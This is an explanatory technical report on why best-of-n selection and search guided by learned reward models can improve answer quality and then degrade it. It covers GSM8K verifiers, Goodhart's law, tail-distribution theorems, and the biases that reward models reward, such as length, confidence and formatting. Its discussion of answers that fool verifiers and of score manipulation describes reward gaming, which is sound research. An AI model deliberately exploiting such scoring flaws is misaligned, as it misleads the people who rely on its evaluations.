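# Rise-then-fall scaling of best-of-n and search guided by learned reward models

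## What is the rise-then-fall pattern, and where was it first seen?

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without training it further. The model writes n candidate answers to the same question, a second model scores each one, and the user receives the candidate with the highest score. A larger pool is more likely to contain a good answer, so quality should improve with n, though more and more slowly. It does in many experiments, but in others it improves up to a certain n and then gets worse, even though the scores of the selected answers keep rising. The usual explanation is that the scores are only estimates of quality, and choosing the top score from a large pool tends to pick answers that were scored too high.

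Researchers call selection this strong *overoptimization* and treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) states that optimizing against a fixed learned score almost always raises that score, but improves the answers by human standards only for an initial period, after which they often get worse. The same thing can happen when developers use the score to train a language model by reinforcement learning, and some of the early evidence comes from such training. Best-of-n is simpler because the language model stays fixed and only the amount of selection changes. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* recommends it for empirical work on the problem because it performs reliably and its mathematics is easy.

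### The experiment on grade-school mathematics

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI reported the best-known early example of the rise-then-fall pattern in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They had put together GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic and that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets 6. A solution that goes wrong at one step rarely recovers, and even the largest language models of 2021 did badly on these problems.

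The researchers first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the 7,500 training problems. They then had it write 100 solutions to each problem and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. Finally, they trained another model, the verifier, on the marked solutions to output the probability that a solution is correct. Marking this way takes little work, but it counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right number by faulty reasoning.

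For each test problem, the first model again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one with the highest probability. With six billion parameters (6B) in each model, this slightly outperformed a single answer from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters. The gain was about the same as that from a thirtyfold increase in model size. In its summary of the work, OpenAI reported that the system scored 55% on a test where a small sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%.

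A pool of 100 solutions was a compromise between accuracy and compute. Cobbe and colleagues also had the same 6B verifier, trained on 100 solutions per problem, choose from larger pools. Accuracy rose until the pool reached 400 solutions per problem, then declined. Their interpretation was that "the risk of finding adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighs the benefits of search. The result is a single curve for one size of verifier on one dataset.

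Another finding in the paper fits that reading. The authors also chose the final answer by a vote among several of the highest-scoring solutions, instead of returning the top one. With a pool of 100 solutions, it was best to include only the top 3 to 5 in the vote. With a pool of 3,200, the best number was about 30, which is less than 1% of the pool, so the verifier's scores still exclude nearly all the solutions. But the highest-scoring solution in a large pool is evidently not very reliable, and agreement among the solutions just below it adds information that the ranking lacks.

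Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier, and verification remained effective even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. They infer that the verifier may often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell a given generator's solutions apart, rather than checking the reasoning thoroughly. In one of their examples, a 175B verifier scored a solution as correct although its second step subtracts 400 from the price of a diamond jewel instead of the price of a gold one, as the problem requires.

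By default, the verifier gave a probability after every token (a word or piece of a word). A version that scored only the finished solution learned faster at first but soon overfitted, until the authors added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Verification brought no benefit when there were too few training problems. The authors believe that the verifier then memorizes final answers before it learns anything more general about correct reasoning.

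### Terms and selection rules

Terms vary from paper to paper, so this report uses the following definitions. The *generator* is the language model that writes the candidates. In the experiment above, it was GPT-3 fine-tuned on word problems. A *reward model* is a learned model that scores an answer, and its score stands in for the true measure of quality. A reward model trained to judge correctness, like the one Cobbe and colleagues used, is usually called a *verifier*.

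An *outcome reward model* learns from labels on whole answers, such as a label marking a solution correct because its final answer, 6, is right. *A Survey on Feedback-based Multi-step Reasoning for Large Language Models on Mathematics* (2025) credits Cobbe and colleagues with pioneering this type of model. A *process reward model* learns from labels on single steps. It might give the first two lines of a solution 0.98 and 0.95, and the third line, which contains an addition error, 0.05. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) describes training on step labels as generally better for judging complete solutions, but cautions that a typical reward model may overlook where an incomplete solution is heading.

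Chat has no answer key, so the reward model learns from human comparisons instead. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard model in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. The probability that they choose the first is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). People should therefore prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time if it leads by one point, and about 88% of the time if it leads by two. Only differences between scores have meaning, since adding ten points to every score doesn't change the predictions.

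The *proxy score* is the score the reward model gives an answer, such as a 0.92 probability that a solution is correct. The *true score* measures the quality we actually want. It is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one or, in chat, how often people prefer the answer to a fixed alternative. The *turnover point* is the number of candidates at which the average true score peaks, which was 400 in the GSM8K experiment.

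There are several ways to turn a pool of candidates into one answer:

- *Best-of-n* returns the candidate with the highest proxy score. Of 100 solutions with scores up to 0.97, it returns the one with 0.97.
- *Weighted best-of-n* adds up the proxy scores of all candidates that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest sum. Two solutions ending in 6, with scores of 0.5 each, beat one solution ending in 8 with a score of 0.9.
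- *Majority voting* ignores the reward model and returns the most frequent final answer. If 40 of 100 solutions end in 6 and no other answer has as many, it returns 6.

*Beam search* uses the reward model earlier, before the solutions are complete. The generator might write 16 versions of the first step. The search keeps the four with the highest scores, has the generator write four continuations of each, keeps the best four of those, and so on to the end. *Lookahead search* also simulates some further steps before scoring each step, because incomplete solutions are difficult to score.

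*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct, whether or not it is selected. If 100 attempts at each problem produce at least one correct solution for 80 out of 100 problems, coverage is 80%. No rule for choosing among those candidates can solve a larger share of the problems.

### A worked example

Suppose that the correct answer to a problem is 18, and that a generator and a verifier have produced these five candidates.

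| Candidate | Final answer | Proxy score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26 | 0.92 | no |
| B | 18 | 0.80 | yes |
| C | 18 | 0.70 | yes |
| D | 14 | 0.20 | no |
| E | 14 | 0.10 | no |

Best-of-n returns 26, which is wrong. Weighted best-of-n returns 18 because its two solutions have a combined score of 1.50, against 0.92 for 26 and 0.30 for 14. Majority voting gives 18 and 14 two votes each, so it needs a tie-breaking rule. If a sixth candidate also ends in 14, with a score of 0.15, majority voting returns 14 and the other two results don't change, so each method returns a different answer.

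Weighted best-of-n needs scores with a fixed zero, such as probabilities. Subtracting 0.75 from every score in the table reduces the sum for 18 to zero, so 26 wins with 0.17. The subtraction would not change the result of best-of-n or majority voting. A reward model trained on comparisons determines only the differences between scores, so its raw output does not suit the weighted rule. Chat answers also seldom share a final answer to count. For both reasons, experiments on chat mostly use plain best-of-n, while those on mathematics can use all three rules.

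The same five candidates are enough to produce a rise and a fall. Suppose we draw a pool of n from them at random and apply best-of-n to it. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula that avoids simulating the draws. If we sort all N candidates from the lowest proxy score to the highest, the candidate in position i wins in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible pools, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Averaging over the winners gives the following.

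| Pool size n | Average proxy score of the selected answer | Chance that the selected answer is correct | Chance that the pool contains a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 0.77 | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 0.86 | 40% | 90% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 20% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0% | 100% |

The turnover point is at two candidates. A second candidate helps because the verifier correctly ranks B and C above D and E, but each further candidate hurts because it makes the pool more likely to include A, a wrong answer that the verifier ranks above all the others. The proxy score and the coverage rise throughout, so the fall can't be detected from either. A real experiment averages such curves over hundreds of problems, and on many of them the verifier's top-ranked answer is right, so the fall is usually far gentler.

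### Fall, plateau and crossover

Three different things can go wrong as the amount of search grows, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

The table above shows an absolute fall, meaning that the same method gives worse answers with more candidates than with fewer. To show such a fall, an experimenter needs the true score of the selected answer at several values of n. In mathematics, the true score is accuracy against an answer key, which is easy to measure and beyond dispute. In chat, it is human preference, which takes a lot of work to measure because people have to judge a new set of answers for each n.

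Many experiments on chat therefore use a substitute for human judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which first fitted a mathematical law to the rise and fall, uses a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. This model provides the labels used to train the proxy reward model and later grades the answers the proxy selects. The gold model is usually much larger than the proxy, to mimic the fact that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. This setup makes it practical to measure precise curves, although strictly speaking they describe the disagreement between two models.

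Nakano and colleagues used a different kind of judge, a second reward model trained on a separate part of the human data. It predicted human preference well for n up to 64. They expected it to overestimate human preference at large enough n, because selection would eventually exploit the judge's errors too. Human preference may therefore be falling even when such a judge's scores stay flat or rise, but a drop in those scores is stronger evidence of a real decline.

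A plateau is a milder failure, in which more candidates stop helping but do no harm beyond using extra compute. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one sample, kept growing with the number of samples over four orders of magnitude. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines the pattern behind this growth, in which the negative logarithm of coverage follows a power law in the number of attempts. Where a computer can check answers automatically, as with code or formal proofs, higher coverage directly improves results. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, one model solved 15.9% of the issues with one sample and 56% with 250. Without an automatic check, results from majority voting and reward models levelled off beyond several hundred samples.

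Measuring coverage alongside accuracy helps explain a plateau. If both are flat, the generator is producing no new correct answers. If coverage still rises while accuracy stays level, the selection rule is failing to pick correct answers that are in the pool. Coverage alone cannot reveal a fall, because adding a candidate never removes a correct one. It is still useful for choosing a generator. Cobbe and colleagues, who called it test@100, stopped fine-tuning their generator after two passes over the training data because test@100 peaked within the first few passes and then degraded sharply, as the generator grew overconfident and its solutions became less varied.

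The remaining case is a crossover between two methods. In an invented example, beam search solves 30%, 34% and 36% of a set of problems at three increasing compute budgets, while best-of-n, which samples its solutions independently, solves 24%, 33% and 40%. Beam search improves at every step but is worse than best-of-n at the largest budget. A plot of only the difference between them slopes downward, which may lead someone to report that search "degrades". A fall can be identified from one method's accuracy alone, but identifying a crossover requires the accuracy of both methods at equal compute, including the compute used by the reward model and any simulated steps.

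### Early evidence from summaries and long answers

The first best-of-n experiments with reward models of human preference came a year before GSM8K. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people compare summaries of Reddit posts and trained reward models on the comparisons. To see how selecting for a high score affects quality, they applied best-of-n to summaries from a 1.3B generator, with n as high as 2,048. Human labelers then compared the selected summaries with those written by the people who wrote the posts. The team ran the experiment with three reward models and also with ROUGE, an older automatic measure of the overlap between a summary and a reference text.

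When ROUGE was used for best-of-n selection, human preference rose and then fell as n increased. It peaked sooner and at a substantially lower rate than with any of the reward models, and the data suggested that it then fell much faster. The comparison leaves open some decline under the learned reward models as well, but the paper gives no n at which it begins. The paper's clear fall under best-of-n was for ROUGE, which is a fixed formula. The GSM8K curve showed a clear fall for a learned model a year later.

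The paper's more dramatic curve comes from reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of generators to maximize the score of an earlier version of their reward model, each with a weaker penalty than the last for diverging from the original generator. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, human preference fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the two became anti-correlated, with people liking the summaries less as their scores rose.

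Reinforcement learning was taken much further than best-of-n. The distance is usually measured by the *KL divergence*, which gives in nats (units of the natural logarithm) how far optimization has moved the distribution of answers from the generator's own. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. A pool of 64 comes to 3.2 nats, a pool of 400 to 5.0 and a pool of 2,048 to only 6.6, since each further nat takes nearly three times as many candidates. The reinforcement-learning series extended to about 250 nats. Nats are not equivalent across the two methods, because labelers found their summaries about equally good at the same average proxy score, although the reinforcement-learning models had moved further from the original generator to reach that score. Still, the collapse at the far end of the reinforcement-learning series is poor evidence about what happens with a few hundred candidates.

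Stiennon and colleagues also looked for summaries that their reward models overrate, and found that the models were biased toward length. When a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7B model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. On posts from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, the 1.3B model usually rated a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end. Summaries with such features are likely to turn up in a pool of two thousand.

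The WebGPT experiment used long answers instead of summaries. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to research questions in a text-based web browser and answer them in a paragraph with references. They trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons and tried best-of-n with n of 4, 16 and 64. Human judges preferred the 175B model's best-of-64 answers over its single answers in 68% of comparisons, and over answers people had written with the same browser in 56%.

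Best-of-n did no visible harm in this range. Reinforcement learning against the same reward model did worse, with its answers winning only 58% of comparisons with the baseline. Nakano and colleagues suggest as one possible reason that the reward model's training data came largely from the plain generator and from best-of-n, which may have made it more robust to this form of selection. They advise using some best-of-n "but not too much" because, for a given amount of computing at answer time, a larger model with fewer candidates can beat a smaller model with more, not because they saw quality fall as candidates were added. Sixty-four candidates was also a small pool, and results with the GSM8K verifier were still improving well beyond that size.

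### An early counterexample

Two years after GSM8K, Lightman and colleagues (2023) tested best-of-n on mathematics with many more solutions per problem, and accuracy with their process reward model did not fall within the range they tested. They drew up to 1,860 solutions per problem, more than four times the number at which the 6B verifier had peaked, and used problems from MATH, which are considerably harder than those in GSM8K. The process reward model was trained on about 800,000 human labels of single steps from 75,000 solutions. Choosing the best of 1,860 solutions with this model solved 78.2% of a representative subset of the test problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for majority voting. The process reward model's lead widened as the number of solutions grew.

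The step labels can't be given all the credit, because too much else had changed since 2021. The models were far larger and the problems were different. Human labeling now prioritized solutions that reached a wrong answer but that the current reward model scored highly, which are the ones best-of-n would select. The outcome reward model, which learned from final answers much as the GSM8K verifier had, was also still almost three points ahead of majority voting at 1,860 candidates.

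## Why does true quality fall while the reward model's score keeps rising?

The GSM8K verifier and the process reward model of Lightman and colleagues both produced scoring errors, but accuracy fell only with the GSM8K verifier. Scoring errors alone therefore can't explain a fall. It also matters which answers have large errors and how many of those answers rank at the very top.

### Why noise alone is not enough

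Random noise in the scores causes the winner's score to overstate its quality, and the winner of a larger pool is likely to be luckier. But this doesn't imply that the winner of a large pool will be worse than the winner of a small one.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* works out the simplest case, in which the proxy score X̂ is the true score X plus noise Z that is independent of X. If both have a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the average true score of the answers with proxy score x̂ is

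E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The fraction at the end is the share of the variance in proxy scores due to real differences in quality. If quality and noise vary equally, the fraction is one half, and an answer that scores 3 points above average is expected to be 1.5 points better than average. If the variance of the noise is nine times as large as that of quality, the same answer is expected to be only 0.3 points better. But the fraction is never negative, so a higher proxy score always goes with a higher expected true score.

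Suppose quality and noise both have mean 0 and variance 1. The best of 4 answers then has an average proxy score of 1.46 and an average true score of 0.73. These averages rise to 3.55 and 1.77 for the best of 100, and to 4.58 and 2.29 for the best of 1,000. The gap between the proxy and true scores more than triples, but the true score rises throughout.

This gap is an example of *regressional Goodhart*, a term from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy. Selection partly favors noise in the proxy score, so true quality improves less than the score indicates. Because true scores eventually fell in its experiments, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* concludes that the noise must have some other distribution or that another effect must be at work. The likely main cause, according to the paper, is *extremal Goodhart*, in which selection reaches unusual answers for which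 the learned relation between score and quality no longer holds.

Their example is answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that length is good without limit. The highest-scoring of four answers may be slightly longer than average and somewhat better. The highest-scoring of a thousand may be longer than anything in the training data, at a point where more length adds nothing or annoys the reader. This error is a form of distribution shift. It always favours longer answers and grows as selection gets stronger, so it isn't due to luck. The authors had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones, but the paper doesn't test how much of the measured fall in quality comes from this effect.

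The taxonomy has two further categories. *Causal Goodhart* arises when a feature and quality have a common cause. For instance, informative answers may be both longer and better, but selecting for length produces longer answers without adding information. The authors expect this to look much like regressional Goodhart. *Adversarial Goodhart* requires a model that actively manipulates the score, and the authors considered their models too weak for that. The "adversarial" solutions that Cobbe and colleagues blamed for the fall on GSM8K are wrong solutions that happen to score well, which doesn't require the model to manipulate anything.

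### From scores to ranks

Best-of-n uses only the order of the reward model's scores, so we can replace each answer's score with its quantile u, the share of the generator's answers to the same question that score lower. The calibration curve Q(u) gives the average true score of answers at quantile u, which for math problems is the share of them that are correct. For the five candidates in the worked example above, the curve is 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 from the lowest reward model score to the highest.

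The average true score of the selected answer, V(n), follows from this curve in three steps. A random answer is equally likely to be at any quantile. An answer at quantile u wins if the other n − 1 candidates all rank below it, which has probability u^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could be the winner, so the winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging Q with this weight gives

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

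Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) base their analysis of best-of-n in *Whether or Where?* on this identity, which they credit to Khalaf and colleagues. The identity is exact whenever ties have probability zero. The WebGPT formula in the previous section is its counterpart for a finite set of candidates.

With one candidate, the weight is the same everywhere, and V(1) is the average true score of all answers. As n grows, the weight moves toward u = 1. The winner's average quantile is n/(n + 1), or 0.80 for a pool of 4 and 0.99 for a pool of 100. For large n, the winner has about a 63% chance of coming from the top 1/n of the generator's answers and a 95% chance from the top 3/n. The quality of best-of-100 therefore depends mostly on the answers with the top 1% of scores, and the quality of best-of-1,000 on those with the top 0.1%.

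A defect further up the ranking than this has almost no effect. Gui and colleagues prove that if two calibration curves differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, their values of V(n) differ by at most nδ times the range of the true score. If a verifier is wrong only about the top one in 10,000 answers, accuracy with 100 candidates can change by at most one percentage point. With 10,000 candidates, the winner usually comes from that defective part. So a curve that is still rising at the largest n tested doesn't rule out a later fall, and that includes the curve from Lightman and colleagues, which stops at 1,860 solutions.

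Gui and colleagues also prove that V cannot change direction more times than Q. If Q never falls, neither does V. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V also has a single peak, which may be at n = 1.

Adding one more candidate to a pool of n changes the result only if the new candidate outranks the current winner. The probability that the current winner is below quantile u and the new candidate is above it is uⁿ(1 − u), so a rise or fall in Q at u contributes to the value of the extra candidate with that weight. As n grows, the weight shrinks much faster at low quantiles than at high ones, so once the fall in Q near the top outweighs the rise lower down, it also does so for every larger pool.

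If Q has a single peak, it is therefore safe to stop at the first n where adding another candidate doesn't increase Q. However, experiments usually report averages over many problems. If Q peaks early for some problems and late for others, the average can have several peaks even though each problem has only one.

### A fall in numbers

Suppose 30% of the answers in the bottom half of the reward model's ranking are correct, 70% of those between the 50th and 99th percentiles, and 20% of those in the top 1%. The scores are informative almost everywhere, but most of the answers with the very highest scores are wrong.

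All n candidates fall in the lower half with probability 0.5ⁿ, and none falls in the top 1% with probability 0.99ⁿ. The winner therefore comes from the lower half with probability 0.5ⁿ, from the middle group with probability 0.99ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ, and from the top 1% with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Multiplying these by 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2 and collecting terms gives

V(n) = 0.2 + 0.5(0.99ⁿ) − 0.4(0.5ⁿ).

| Candidates n | Chance that the winner is from the top 1% | Chance that the winner is correct |
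|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.495 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.590 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.655 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.664 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.626 |
| 53 | 41% | 0.494 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.383 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.238 |

Accuracy peaks at six candidates, drops below that of a random pick at 53 and approaches 0.2, while the winner's proxy score keeps rising.

Even a rare defect can make accuracy fall after a few candidates, because the expected gain from adding another candidate shrinks much faster than the expected loss. Here only one answer in a hundred is overrated, yet accuracy peaks at six candidates. A seventh has a 0.8% chance of moving the winner out of the lower half, which would raise accuracy by 0.4, for an expected gain of 0.0031. It has a 0.9% chance of moving the winner into the top 1%, which would lower accuracy by 0.5, for an expected loss of 0.0047. With each further candidate, the gain halves while the loss shrinks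 by only 1%.

Such a defect barely changes statistics that average over all answers. If the top 1% were as good as the answers just below it, overall accuracy would be 0.500 instead of 0.495.

### Which errors bend the curve down

The identity shows that V can fall only if Q falls, but it doesn't explain why Q falls. Gui and colleagues explain this for the case where the proxy score is a bounded true score plus an independent error. This case includes mathematics, where true scores are 0 or 1.

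In this example, half of the generator's answers to a problem are correct. A proxy score of 6 can come from a correct answer with an error of 5 or a wrong answer with an error of 6. If errors of 5 are much more common than errors of 6, the answer is probably correct. If they are about equally common, the score is almost no evidence either way. The table makes this comparison for four kinds of error. The first three distributions have scale 1. In the last row, the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong answers and 1 for correct ones.

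| Distribution of errors | Chance correct at score 2 | At score 4 | At score 6 | At score 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 82% | 97% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 71% | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Gaussian, larger for wrong answers | 69% | 37% | 2% | under 0.1% | 0% |

Large Gaussian errors become rare so quickly that an error of 6 is about 245 times less likely than an error of 5. This ratio keeps growing with the score, so the top of the ranking consists almost entirely of correct answers. More candidates therefore always help, but slowly. In this example, the winner typically scores about 4 in a pool of 1,450 candidates and about 6 in a pool of about seven million.

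A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails than a normal distribution. In this example, each additional point of error makes an answer 2.7 times rarer, however large the error already is. Beyond a score of 1, a higher score adds no evidence of correctness, so the accuracy of best-of-n levels off above that of a random pick but below 100%.

A Student-t distribution looks much like a bell curve but produces far more extreme values, especially with few degrees of freedom. An error of 10 is nearly as common as an error of 9, so a score of 10 barely helps distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Moderately high scores are still informative, and the chance that an answer is correct peaks at a score of about 2.3. At higher scores, that chance falls back toward the average for all answers, so best-of-n eventually does no better than choosing at random.

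The last row ends even lower, although all its errors are Gaussian. Errors on wrong answers have a larger standard deviation, so a wrong answer needs an error of four standard deviations to score 6, while a correct answer needs five. Extreme scores therefore come overwhelmingly from wrong answers, even though correct answers start one point higher. In general, when Gaussian errors are largest at one level of true quality, best-of-n converges to that level. If that level is below average, heavy selection does worse than a random choice.

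Gui and colleagues show that, when errors are independent, Q rises for every possible distribution of true scores if and only if the error density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upward. Gaussian and Laplace errors meet this condition, but Student-t errors do not. They also show that mixing in a heavy-tailed component, however rare, eventually brings the true score back to average, so making such errors rarer only delays the decline.

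Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. When both score distributions are Gaussian, accuracy rises and then falls as n grows if correct answers have a higher mean score (μ_c > μ_w) and wrong answers have a larger standard deviation (σ_w > σ_c). This is because the wider spread of the wrong answers' scores eventually matters more than the higher average of the correct answers' scores.

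The maximum of n Gaussian scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). Setting the two maxima equal gives a scale for the turnover point:

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

In the last row of the table, the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, so n* is about 7. If the standard deviations differed by only 0.25, n* would be about 3,000, so a modest change in the spread of the scores can move the turnover point a long way. The formula roughly estimates where the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one. It doesn't give the exact peak, and it leaves out the proportion of answers that are correct.

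Yano and colleagues point out that the start and the end of the curve depend on different things. A second candidate improves accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. In the last row of the table it does so 71% of the time, so accuracy rises from 50% to about 60% at n = 2 before eventually falling to zero. Conversely, a reward model that ranks most pairs wrongly but gives its very highest scores to correct answers would make accuracy fall first and rise later.

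### Tests on synthetic scores

Gui and colleagues checked their theorems by simulation. They drew true scores from a bounded uniform distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and added various kinds of error, scaled so that the correlation between proxy and true scores ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. Each setting had 20,000 pools of 512 candidates. They counted a fall only if the drop from the peak to n = 512 was statistically clear.

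With Gaussian errors, the true score was highest at n = 512 for all six correlations. With Laplace errors, it mostly levelled off and never clearly fell. With Student-t errors, it fell at every correlation when there were 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall. The tails are then so close to Gaussian that the decline lies far beyond the tested range.

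More accurate scores delayed the fall and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 candidates to 32 and shrank the subsequent drop from about 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of the true score. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, the peak came at 128 candidates and the drop was only 0.02 standard deviations. The fall remained in these cases even with better scoring, but it could be too small to matter in practice.

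The largest drops occurred when the errors were Gaussian but larger for worse answers. At a correlation of 0.5, the true score peaked at four candidates and then fell by 1.94 standard deviations. The best possible answer was 1.73 standard deviations above average, so the selected answers must have ended up below average. At a correlation of 0.8, the true score peaked at 32 candidates and then fell by 0.60 standard deviations, even though the proxy still ranked about 83% of answer pairs correctly. At 0.9 and above, no clear fall appeared within 512 candidates.

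Making the errors larger for better answers had the opposite effect, and the true score was highest at n = 512 in all six settings. The true score also didn't fall when the errors were equally large at both ends of the quality range, because the best answers had errors as large as those of the worst answers and started from a higher true score. Large errors are therefore dangerous mainly when they are concentrated on bad answers. The researchers chose the error distributions, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but can't show which case describes a real reward model.

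### Heavy tails and the limits of independent error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had earlier proved a related result for true scores that may have no upper limit. They studied how the average true score of answers above a proxy-score threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and have sufficiently heavier tails than the true scores, this average returns to the original generator's average. If the errors have light tails and true scores are unbounded, the average grows without limit.

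They were mainly concerned with reinforcement learning that penalizes KL divergence from the original generator. If the proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while barely diverging from the original, by occasionally producing an answer with an enormous score. The penalty then provides no protection, and the true score may not improve.

Best-of-n is less exposed to this extreme version. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed distributions, the proxy score under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n, and concludes that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart behaviour for this class. But the bound limits only the proxy score, so the true score can still return to average. Gui and colleagues predict such a return for distributions with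 tails heavier than Laplace, some of which belong to this class.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in real reward models. They used the Starling 7B-alpha reward model to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were approximately normally distributed. When they searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores, they found only modest scores. They take this as evidence, though not proof, that the errors are light-tailed too.

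This evidence is weaker for best-of-n than it looks, because best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores. A transformation that preserves this order can turn a heavy-tailed histogram into a bell curve without changing which answer is selected. A verifier that outputs probabilities never gives a score above 1, but it may still rank wrong answers highest. Checking whether its top scores are reliable requires measuring how many of the top-scoring answers are correct.

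If the reward models' errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, the true scores in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* should not have fallen. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of quality, because the features that produce a large error may also make an answer worse. They also mention the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open models they tested did not.

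One of their examples shows that the guarantee can fail without independence, even when the proxy is unbiased. True quality has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary answers, meaning those within one standard deviation of the average, have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other answers have no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the proxy is unbiased. But a proxy score of 8 requires either an answer eight standard deviations better than average or an ordinary answer with an error of at least 7, and the ordinary answer is vastly more likely. Raising the threshold further still selects almost entirely ordinary answers.

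The assumption of independent, additive error also treats a reward model's error as a random draw for each answer. A trained reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time, and its errors depend on what the text contains. If it overrates a certain style, it overrates all the candidates written in that style, and how often they occur depends on the generator. The reward model may therefore rank the top candidates well for one generator and poorly for another. The tail theorems explain how true quality can fall, but predicting a fall in a real system requires knowing which answers the reward model overrates.

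### Features that reward models overrate

Researchers look for features that reward models overrate by changing one property of an answer and seeing how the score changes. Length is the classic case, and Stiennon and colleagues found a bias toward it in 2020. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics problems. It compared a wrong solution first with a concise correct one, which averaged 171 words, and then with a long-winded version of the correct one, which averaged 477. A model with no length bias would choose the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

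The oldest of the five models did no better than chance with the concise solutions but usually chose the correct one when it was long. Several newer models were instead less likely to choose the correct solution when it was long. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. The overrated answers may therefore be rambling ones or concise wrong ones, depending on the model.

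Confidence had a more uniform effect. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers, and all five models scored wrong answers higher without this hedge. Hedging the correct answer reduced accuracy in choosing it by 22.6% on average. A large pool is likely to contain some wrong answers stated with complete confidence, and this bias moves them up the ranking.

Formatting can raise scores too. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) studies five such biases, toward length, multiple paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), current reward models rely on several such features that correlate with one another and each carry some information about quality. Correcting for one can therefore redirect selection toward the others. This also fits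 the account of extremal Goodhart, since a feature that predicts quality fairly well among ordinary answers can mislead when selection pushes it to an extreme.

In mathematics, the main concern is fluent but wrong reasoning. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that removing the question changes the scores of solutions surprisingly little, while removing steps from the solution changes them a lot. The scores appear to depend more on whether a solution is complete and coherent than on whether it answers the question.

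Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran similar tests on two process reward models, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Rephrasing a solution or changing its wordiness appropriately had little effect, shifting its score by an average of 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But inserting an unfounded assumption into the reasoning lowered the Skywork model's score by only 0.15 on average. The Qwen model's score fell by 0.78 on average, though many of the corrupted solutions still scored close to the original.

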